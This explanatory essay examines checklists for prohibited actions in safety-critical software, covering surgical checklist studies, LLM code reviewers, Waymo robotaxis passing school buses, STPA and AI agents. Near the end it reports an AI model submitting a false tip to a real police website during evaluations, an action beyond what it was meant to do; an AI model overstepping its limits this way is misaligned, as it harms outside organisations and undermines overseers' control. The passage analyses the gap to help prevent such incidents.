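The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results at eight hospitals around the world before and after surgical teams adopted the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist, with nearly 4,000 patients in each period. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

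*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error allowed for a drop of up to about 20 percent in the odds of death, but not for the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues had seen.

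Supporters of the checklist point to differences in how hospitals introduced it. At the eight hospitals in the 2009 study, local teams trained the staff and promoted the checklist. Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly every operation, but the Ontario study didn't observe whether surgical teams carried out the steps. That study also covered only the three months before and the three months after each hospital started using the checklist, which may have been too little time for habits to change. Sceptics note that the 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so part of the fall in deaths and complications could have come from other improvements, or from staff being more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

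Surgical checklists are reminders, so neither result is much evidence about finding faults in code. The Ontario study is more relevant to how much a ticked box establishes, because hospitals recorded almost complete compliance and patients' outcomes barely changed.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can check code against a long list far faster than people can, and some companies already use them this way. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes an industrial system with two AI agents. One turns written requirements into rules, and the other looks for evidence on each rule in the source code. The first agent leaves out words like "strong" and "instantly" unless it can tie them to something measurable. This keeps uncheckable items off the list, but someone still has to review what the agent left out, because a vague word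 can refer to a real hazard.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested how well models can judge, without running code, whether it meets a written requirement. The test used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models often rejected correct code and accepted some faulty code. They rejected correct code more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the problem and fix it. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date.

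Rejecting correct code is the safer mistake, but people who get many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. Jin and Chen propose testing each objection by running both the original code and the model's corrected version. If the original passes every test, the objection is doubtful. For a prohibition, the tests would have to include attempts at the forbidden action, since code could pass ordinary tests that don't include any.

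Using two models does not guarantee a reliable answer either. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examines the rules that developers write for AI coding agents and whether the code obeys them. In a pilot round on rules that held, two language models gave the same label to 78 percent of the items. The kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 64 percent agreement. The researchers then wrote more precise criteria for labeling these cases.

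None of these studies compared the same model with and without a checklist, so they do not show whether a checklist improves a model's review.

### Writing items that reviewers can use

The experiments give some guidance on how to design a checklist of prohibitions, though the evidence is stronger for some features than for others.

**Specific questions.** Akinola and Osofisan give "Is the inspected artifact correct?" as an example of a question that doesn't help a reviewer. For the solar array, "Is deployment safe?" is equally unhelpful. A better item would be "Which line rejects slr_dply_mc_pwr_test during ascent, and which test log shows the rejection?" No experiment has isolated the effect of such wording, but reviewers can miss a flaw when an item relies on knowledge they lack, as some participants did with the MD5 flaw.

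The better question also requires evidence, not just a "yes". The Bosch experiments support this best, because the more successful readers had to hand in their call graphs, descriptions and test cases. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which presents a benchmark for coding agents, includes a useful rule for human raters: "Do not write a note that would fit any other item." The raters also had to reject any item they couldn't settle and explain why. Jin and Chen's results suggest that a written explanation isn't enough, at least from a model. The reviewer should supply something another person can check, such as a line number or a log.

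Guides to inspection usually recommend keeping a checklist to one page, or about 25 items. There is little experimental support for this, since Braz and colleagues' seven-item list did not do significantly better than their 22-item list. A team can't shorten a list of prohibitions by dropping hazards, but it can split the review into several sessions or start with the items that a change could affect. Changing the order between reviewers may also help, because reviewers comment more on the files they see first.

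Adding a second, independent reader has the clearest support. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) varied the number of inspectors on a commercial product while its developers were building it. According to a summary by Laitenberger and colleagues, two inspectors did significantly better than one, but four did little better than two.

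The second reviewer should see all the evidence but not the first reviewer's label. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's labels and accepted 34 of 40 in one group of rules. Seeing the labels probably made agreement more likely. Five of the six disagreements arose because the review sheet left out two fields of information, and they had little to do with the code.

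Even a well-designed review by two people will miss some faults. If pairs miss paths to prohibited actions as often as Hatton's pairs missed faults in C, they would miss about one path in four. For the most dangerous actions, ticking an item should therefore also require evidence that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the path, such as a test of a gate that every command has to pass through.

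## Robotaxis and stopped school buses: one prohibition, several ways to break it

In 2025 and 2026, cameras in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software to prevent the violations, but more followed. Two federal agencies are investigating: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents and near misses.

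No public document shows what checklist Waymo used for this rule, or whether it used one. The case is still useful because the prohibition is simple and the public record describes several ways the cars broke it.

### The rule

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In Texas, section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* applies to drivers approaching from either direction when a bus has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus is showing its signal, drivers must stop before reaching it and wait until the bus moves, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the signal turns off. A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250.

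For a car that has stopped, the rule has the same "weak until" form as the one for the solar array:

```
(not proceed) W (bus moves or bus driver signals or signal off)
```

Video can show whether a car drove on too soon, but it is harder to check whether the car was required to stop. Drivers are exempt if the bus is on a separate roadway, meaning one separated from theirs by a barrier, a dividing section or a strip closed to vehicles. A left-turn lane doesn't count as a separation. The software therefore has to recognise the bus and its signals, and also classify the road as the law does.

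The rule requires a car to stop and to stay stopped. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all. A test that ended once the car stopped would have passed many of these cars.

### Two rules in conflict

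Waymo explained one cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Sometimes a car yielded to a school bus, then drove on because its software determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.

A much simplified version of the conflict looks like this (Waymo hasn't published its code, and the real software is certainly more complicated):

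```
if bus_signals_on:              action = "hold"
if impeding(priority_vehicle):  action = "proceed"
```

When both conditions are true, the second line overwrites the first. A reviewer checking that the car holds for a school bus could still find the first line and tick the item, because each line makes sense by itself. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check whether anything else in the software can release the hold.

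Waymo's update ranked the two rules, so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority over not impeding other vehicles. But a car waiting for a school bus may then block an ambulance that comes up behind it, and section 545.066 has no exception for that case. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority there and record the decision, and a checklist with one prohibition per line doesn't prompt anyone to do this. Forty rules make 780 pairs, and although most pairs can never conflict, someone has to find the ones that can.

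A later recall may have involved a similar conflict. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones. The software had "prioritized avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failed to recognize the construction zone", according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. This description doesn't establish whether the cars ranked the rules wrongly, failed to detect that a rule applied, or both.

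### A release that changed something else

The software already had features to keep cars from impeding priority vehicles before the summer of 2025. Waymo reported that the faulty behaviour appeared only with the August 20 release, which it deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software in some cars wrongly detected that the car was impeding a school bus.

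In the simplified code, this can happen without a change to either line, because only the result of `impeding()` has to change. The earlier releases probably followed the rule because the two conditions were rarely true together, not because anything prevented the second line from overriding the first.

This makes it risky to carry a tick forward to a new release. A team that compared two releases and found the school bus rule unchanged would be wrong to keep the old tick, because the change was in the predictions that the rule's competitor relied on. In driving software, predictions of what others will do affect nearly every manoeuvre, so repeating the tests for each prohibition on every release is probably safer than working out which ticks a change affects.

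A long driving record doesn't solve this problem. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but all of those miles came before the August release. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that if the failures were new, the earlier miles were apparently driven on different software and didn't predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

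New driving would also have been slow to reveal the fault. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, or some 18 million between mid-September and mid-November. Waymo linked 12 citations from that period to the fault, or one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, 100,000 miles of test driving would have had a 94 percent chance of producing no citations. The true rate of violations was probably higher, since a violation could lead to a citation only if somebody recorded the car. Tests aimed at stopped school buses would have been much more efficient.

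Waymo found the fault by monitoring its cars in service. The first event it later traced to the fault was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it while the bus's stop arm was still out. In October, engineers noticed that such events had become more common and identified the cause. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles.

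Waymo had already repaired all the affected vehicles with an update when it filed the recall on December 10. It reported no collisions from the recalled behaviour and said that the pedestrian-detection sensors had kept working while the cars passed the buses. It also said it had successfully validated the update, but gave no details of the tests.

### Violations after the update

The school district disagreed that the problem was solved. In a November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

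The five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. The district's 19 recordings end on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the installation finished three days later. For a large fleet, a checklist item should record how many vehicles have the new version as well as whether that version exists.

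That explanation doesn't account for the later violations. Cameras recorded more on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The NTSB lists another on January 14, and Talk1370, a local radio station, reported one on March 25.

In early December, the district had lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions, so the session may not have tested the software then in use. Even if it did, four hours without a violation would have shown little.

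The conflict between the two rules was probably not the only cause, even in the autumn. Waymo attributed 12 citations to it, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations were not among them. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported in January that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release.

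An Atlanta incident on September 22 prompted NHTSA's first investigation. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo said the bus had been blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the car did not detect the signals that trigger the prohibition, and a better ranking of the rules would not have helped.

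### The remote worker's answer

The best-documented later violation involved a person. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, places it on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in clear weather. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and an empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The street has a left-turn lane but no divider, so the rule applied to traffic in both directions.

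The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. After three ordinary cars passed the bus in the adjacent lane, the Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth ordinary car passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

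The software cautiously stopped and asked a remote worker. The block failed because a single wrong answer was enough to release the car. NASA's item d guards against this kind of mistake by requiring at least two independent actions before an operator can override the software. An engineer tracing paths to the prohibited action would have to list the remote worker as an initiator, just as NASA lists the people who run test scripts.

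The wording of the question may also matter, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A "No" could refer to either, so the car can't compare the answer with what its sensors detect. Two separate questions would allow that comparison. The NTSB has not said what the worker could see or why they answered "No", and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

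Asking a second worker to confirm each "No" would make this mistake less likely but would keep cars waiting longer. In a filing to California's regulator about a power cut in December 2025, Waymo said that cars unsure about a dark traffic light wait until a remote worker responds. When requests surged that evening, responses slowed. A car stuck in a junction is also a hazard, so a team that adds a confirmation has to check that it has enough staff to handle the requests.

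### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the 2025 update was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. By early December, NHTSA had not announced whether the update was adequate. The causes of the later incidents remain undetermined.

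NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the update. That period is much longer than the roughly two months that the recalled behaviour lasted before the update was complete, so violations didn't necessarily become more frequent. The public figures from Austin include 19 violations before the update and fewer than ten known dates since, so they don't show a majority after it. NHTSA may be counting incidents in other cities or ones that Waymo reported itself. The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

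Waymo's statement deserves some weight. The district's letter reported 1.5 violations a week in the autumn. At that rate, the roughly 20 weeks of school between late March and early November would have produced about 30 citations. If the cameras and the police worked as before, violations in Austin must have become much rarer. They may not have stopped, though, and a clean record in Austin is weaker evidence about cities whose buses have no cameras.

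It is also unclear which software version produced this record. Waymo probably released several versions in those months. It also added 771 vehicles to its Texas fleet in half a year, including a new van model, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Someone would have to show that the older cars' record applies to the van.

### Human drivers break the rule too

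Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger cars. By January 2026, the district's police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, including 24 for Waymo cars. If both counts cover the same period, Waymo cars accounted for about one in 300 citations.

Whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymos. If it was one in 300, they did about as well as human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse, which would be right if the share was about one in 3,000. Nobody has published the actual share.

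The police instead stressed that about 98 percent of the people who received a citation in the first semester didn't receive a second, while Waymo's cars kept reoffending. This comparison is a bit unfair to Waymo, since a fleet meets far more buses than one commuter does, and most drivers never get even one citation. But Waymo's cars share their software, so one successful correction should change the behaviour of all of them, which a ticket can't do for human drivers.

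### Keeping the cars away from the buses

The district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This block would not have depended on the software recognising anything. Waymo refused, believing that its updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

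For the construction zones, Waymo instead restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). It began updating the cars on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25.

Suspending service works even when nobody knows why the software fails. But Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, replacing its trips with human-driven ones for eight hours a day could injure more people than it protects. Koopman mentions narrower measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

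### Checklist items for this rule

NHTSA's questions to Waymo are a good guide to the evidence a reviewer would want. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, and when a car or a remote worker may decide to pass one. It requested all related tests and every related software change since March 2020, with the versions before and after. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

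A team could split "never passes a stopped school bus" into one item for each path:

| How the car could come to pass the bus | Evidence to require before a tick |
|---|---|
| Another rule releases the hold | A simulation that forces the software to judge that it is impeding a priority vehicle while the bus signals are on. The car must stay still |
| The software misses the bus or its signals | Staged and recorded encounters with different bus models, light patterns and viewing angles, including from a side street, with a count of the misses |
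| A remote worker gives a wrong answer | The workers' error rate on questions with known answers, and a test that one "No" can't release the car while its sensors detect a stop arm |
| A new release changes any of these | All the tests above repeated on that release, with the number of vehicles running it |

The forced simulation would probably have exposed the conflict before August 2025, because it doesn't depend on how often the software makes that judgement by itself.

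## Harmful actions that the checklist leaves out

The school bus items cover paths that became publicly known only after Waymo's cars had taken them. A team writing a checklist before its system enters service has no such record, so it has to find the dangerous actions some other way and judge whether it has found enough.

### Errors that began as missing requirements

Many checklists, like Fagan's, are based on past failures, so their value for a new system depends partly on what caused those failures. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of two planetary probes, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

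For each error, Lutz identified the fault in the program, then the human mistake behind it, and then the weakness in the project's methods that made the mistake likely. The faults were of four types:

- **Behavioural faults**, in which a function existed but did the wrong thing, made up 52 percent of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo.
- **Operating faults** were missing operations, often a check that an input was reasonable.
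- **Conditional faults** were nearly always wrong values in a condition or limit, like the 1 typed instead of 2 in the solar array's guard. They had a 73 percent chance of being safety-related.
- **Interface faults** were incorrect interactions with other parts of the system.

The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. The other three types came mainly from people failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of those safety-related errors involved a missing requirement.

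Comparing the code with the specification can't reveal a missing requirement, and a checklist copied from the specification omits the same requirement. Integration testing exposed the errors in Lutz's study, but the study can't show how many other omissions went undetected.

NASA (2023) compiled data on 55 high-impact aerospace software failures and attributed 40 percent of the errors to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements, missing capabilities and the inability to handle unanticipated situations. Because the data cover only serious incidents, a team can't use them to estimate how likely its own checklist is to have a gap. But the figure suggests that omissions are a major cause of failure, even in a field that tests its software heavily.

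### Sixteen questions about requirements

A checklist can help people find omissions if it asks general questions about the requirements. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, have 16 such questions, which Lutz put into plain English. They include:

- Does the specification say what the software does when an input is out of range, or when an expected input never arrives?
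- Does it give the earliest time at which the software will accept each input, and the latest time at which the data still counts as valid?
- Can an input received before startup affect how the software behaves afterwards?
- Does the software use all the data that the sensors send? If it doesn't, the specification has probably left out a required function.

The questions come from a set of 26 formal criteria. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, explains that the researchers derived many of them by going through the parts of a control loop, such as the sensors, the controller and the actuators, and also drew on past accidents. Because the criteria don't come only from past accidents, some of the questions could expose a problem that no earlier system has had. The set has since grown to about 60 criteria, and many of the additions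 concern how people interact with the software.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how such a question might help. The probe's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the software requirements didn't mention this. Programmers had set the software to start early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

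A checklist item such as "never shut down the engines before touchdown" would have identified the action to prohibit without revealing the problem. The question about the earliest acceptable time for an input is more useful, because somebody would have had to decide when the software should start relying on the leg sensors. "After the legs have finished unfolding" would have been a good answer. But a team that didn't know about the false signals could have written "as soon as the software starts" and ticked the item.

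### The checklist on new cockpit displays

*Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, by Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, cites an earlier study in which Lutz compared the checklist with the causes of safety-related errors from spacecraft testing. This is a reasonable first test, but the errors were already known, and it is easier to see that a question covers a known error than to find the error by asking the question.

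Lutz and colleagues then used an extended checklist of 46 items on unfinished requirements for a family of airliner cockpit displays. They first built models of the software, then applied 28 of the items to one component and five to a more complicated one. Together, the modelling and the checklist raised 34 issues:

| Outcome | Issues |
|---|---|
| The project updated its requirements or related documents | 11 |
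| Still open, and referred to the developers | 9 |
| Answered by design details or by the requirements of other software | 8 |
| The analysts had misunderstood something or made an error | 6 |

Between 11 and 20 of the 34 issues were therefore gaps in the requirements, depending on how the developers settled the open ones. One open issue was that the requirements didn't specify that the software should display an icon again after an error had cleared. The three analysts had no experience with cockpit displays, though experts on the project answered their questions. No second group looked for gaps without the checklist, so the study doesn't measure how much the checklist's questions contributed.

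The analysts also used a software version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), working forward from faulty data and behaviour to their consequences. They identified nine possible hazardous situations. One of the most serious was a display that shows the autopilot as off when it is on. Some of this work followed up issues from the checklist, so some of the nine may not have been new. The analysts then worked backwards from the three most serious situations to their causes, but this was less productive because the search soon led to equipment outside the study.

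Engineers couldn't tick or reject many items at that stage. For example, whether any path leads to a hazardous state can depend on design decisions that nobody has made yet. Lutz and colleagues recommend recording why each such item is unresolved and returning to it as the design develops. Engineers who force a yes or no too early lose that information.

### Completeness within a specification

Engineers can prove that a specification is complete in a limited sense. Leveson (1989) calls requirements internally complete if they settle every question that the information in them raises. One part of this is simple enough for a tool to check. Suppose that in some state the software has n rules, and that rule i applies when condition gᵢ is true. The rules cover every case if

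$$g_1 \lor g_2 \lor \dots \lor g_n = \text{true}$$

for all possible inputs. Take a delivery drone with two rules: "if the battery is above 20 percent, continue" and "if the battery is below 20 percent, return". Neither applies at exactly 20 percent, and a tool would report the gap. Leveson's criteria also require a rule for what happens if no input arrives for a given time, which would cover a battery sensor that stops reporting.

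The same drone's specification could pass all these checks without mentioning people on the ground. The tool examines only combinations of the inputs that the engineers listed, so it can't detect a missing input. Leveson notes that covering every case in this way doesn't guarantee that the engineers have specified all their assumptions about the environment.

Leveson considers absolute completeness probably unattainable for most specifications, because "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself". The practical aim is a specification detailed enough to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable software in the respects that matter. For safety, those respects come from the hazard analysis, so if the analysis omits a hazard, an incomplete specification can look sufficient.

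### Deriving unsafe actions from the controls

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Leveson, to look for dangerous actions by examining what the system can do. They first decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of which people, programs and machines control which others, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe and then work out how that could happen.

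Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The table shows the four forms it can take, using the command "descend" for a delivery drone that should stop five metres above a garden and lower a parcel on a line.

| Form | Unsafe case | Possible checklist item |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The battery is nearly empty, but the drone stays at cruising height | Below 15 percent charge, the drone starts descending to a landing site within ten seconds |
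| Provided when unsafe | Somebody is standing under the drone | The drone never descends while it detects a person in the area below |
| Wrong timing or order | The drone starts down before it has cleared the trees around the garden | The drone never starts a delivery descent until it is within one metre of the point above the drop site |
| Wrong duration | The drone keeps descending past five metres, and its propellers reach the customer's head | The drone never goes below five metres during a delivery |

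A team asked to list what the drone must never do would probably think of the person underneath, but could easily miss the nearly empty battery, because the danger there comes from doing nothing. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software followed the rule "never use the thrust reversers in the air". It locked the reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, unless it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water and the software didn't detect the landing. The reversers stayed locked and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, although the software had not broken the rule.

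The fourth form fits the fault in Waymo's school bus recall, where the car stopped correctly but didn't hold long enough.

The table also shows that two items conflict when the battery is nearly empty and somebody is standing below, because one requires the drone to descend and the other forbids it. The team has to decide what the drone does then. It might move sideways while it still has enough power.

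Engineers write each unsafe action with its source, its form, the command, the context and the hazard it leads to. For example, they would link "the flight controller provides the descend command while a person is below" to the hazard of hitting someone. This is already close to a usable checklist item. Leveson and Thomas tell engineers to include an unsafe action even if the system has a safeguard against it, because the safeguard may fail.

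JASA (2025), a Japanese association for embedded systems, gives similar advice. It says engineers should not yet consider whether an unsafe action could really happen at this stage. They can drop an action later if it is plainly impossible, but should record the reason. JASA warns that teams who skip this step and go straight from the diagram to imagining accidents may consider the system from too few angles and leave large gaps. It says the fixed template ensures coverage only to some degree.

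### What the four forms leave open

Leveson and Thomas are more confident and call the four forms "provably complete". This is plausible as a claim about forms, because an unsafe command is either missing or present, and if it is present, the problem must lie in its content, circumstances, timing or duration. A command with the wrong amount or direction, such as one to descend too fast, counts as a version of the second form.

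A complete set of forms doesn't guarantee a complete list of unsafe actions, because the engineers still have to supply the commands, the hazards and the contexts. Suppose they describe each context by k facts that can be true or false, such as "a person is below" or "the battery is low". For c commands, the number of cases to consider is at most

$$4 \times c \times 2^k$$

Suppose a system has 12 commands, and a team describes each situation it can face with six yes-or-no facts. Pairing every command with every combination of facts gives 768 cases to check. A seventh fact would double that to 1,536. If nobody thinks of the seventh fact, the team can check all 768 cases and still miss the danger, because each case covers both the situation where that fact is true and the one where it is false, and the command may be safe in only one of them.

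In another of the handbook's examples, a US Navy pilot transporting missiles carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the aircraft's software, which was designed to switch to a missile in a better position, fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about this feature.

If the control structure had shown only the pilot's command to fire, engineers could have applied all four forms to it without considering that a different missile might be fired. The software also made a decision, so it needed its own place in the diagram. STPA gives engineers a good reason to ask what the software decides, but they still need someone who knows the answer.

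### STPA and older methods

A fault tree starts with an accident or hazard and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it, which is the opposite direction from FMEA. Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with these and other traditional methods, and that in all of them STPA found every cause the older methods found and many more, often involving software or situations in which nothing had failed. They also say STPA took much less time and money.

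These are strong claims from people with a stake in the method, and the handbook gives no counts to support them. It refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Scenario counts would also need careful interpretation, because one team may describe as ten scenarios what another describes as one.

In some of the evaluations, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. This test is more convincing because the right answer is known, and a longer list is no better unless it includes that answer. Judging the results would require knowing how many systems the researchers tried, how they chose them, and whether each team had similar skills and time.

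STPA is likely to do better on some problems. No part had to break for the Navy aircraft to fire the live missile, so an analysis that considers only broken parts would have missed it. But FMEA is well suited to faults like the one in the solar array's shared converter. A project with enough time would probably benefit from using both.

### Checking for gaps without relying on the list

A written list can make omissions harder to notice. Leveson cites experiments in which people who worked from an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people who had no description. In one, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people fault trees with some information left out. Both novices and experts overlooked the missing information, although the experts could be expected to know it. Fischhoff called the effect "out of sight, out of mind".

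A reviewer who receives a finished checklist may have the same difficulty. One easy precaution is to ask reviewers to write down the dangerous actions they can think of before they see the checklist.

If two groups do this separately, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose one group lists 30 dangerous actions and the other lists 24, with 18 in common. The second group has found 18 of the first group's 30, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all dangerous actions, the total is

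$$\frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

The two lists together contain 36 different actions, so about four are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that every action is equally easy to think of. But both groups will think of the obvious actions, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If both work from the same incomplete diagram, they may also share its omissions. A small estimate is therefore weak evidence that the combined list is complete, though a large one is a good reason to keep searching.

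Another approach is to collect prompts from people who have worked on many systems. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, was first published in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards, faults and common mistakes for the team to consider. For many of these prompts, the team must explain why if it decides one doesn't apply. This makes it harder to leave out a subject by accident, though the prompts are also drawn from what people already know. They would help little if a team marked each one "not applicable" and gave a stock reason.

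The search for omitted actions also has to continue after the system enters service. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft during and after deployment. A checklist therefore needs an owner who can add items when operators report something unexpected, and the new items need the same evidence as the old ones.

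### The police tip form

Instructions to an AI agent can have the same kind of gap. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model had reportedly been practising tasks on random web pages, under instructions that barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic's report of October 9, 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions by its models.

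If that account is right, the instructions worked as a denylist that omitted an important action. Starting from the agent's controls might have exposed the gap. An agent that uses a browser can open pages, type, click and submit forms, and checking for STPA's second form of unsafe control action means asking when submitting would be unsafe. One answer is whenever a real organisation will receive the submission. An allowlist that permitted only reading would also have blocked the tip, but it would have limited the model to practising form-filling on copies of websites.

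Anthropic's report also describes other unintended actions on real websites, and the company called their overall impact minimal. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which also protects outside websites from harmful actions that nobody has thought to list.

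## Prohibitions on AI agents that choose their own actions

An AI agent composes its sequence of actions as it runs, unlike a spacecraft that follows stored sequences. The agent consists of a language model and a set of tools, such as functions that look up a booking or send an email. The model writes a tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software runs the call. The software then adds the result to the text the model reads before it writes the next call.

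A reviewer who searches this program for a line that cancels a booking without first checking it will not find one, because a single line runs whatever call the model has written. Whether the model writes "cancel" too early depends on its numerical weights and on everything in the conversation so far.

Listing every possible sequence of tool calls is also impractical. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had 15 tools for handling airline bookings. Those tools allow 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, sequences of ten calls, not counting the different inputs.

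The reviewer can still examine the software between the model and the tools. If every call has to go through that software, it is a natural place for a reference monitor. Terminal access makes the monitor less effective, because one permitted command can start a program that does many things the monitor never checks separately.

### Training, written instructions and an external gate

Developers can put a prohibition in the model's training, in the instructions it reads, or in a gate that checks its calls.

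Training makes the model less likely to perform a prohibited action. A reviewer can confirm what training took place and how often the finished model performed the action in tests. Constitutional AI trains a model on a list of written principles, but Dantas and colleagues point out that two principles may conflict and that there is no way to prove the model complies with any one of them. Test results also apply only to the version tested. Under the 3/n rule, n independent tests without a violation show only, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate under the test conditions is below about 3/n.

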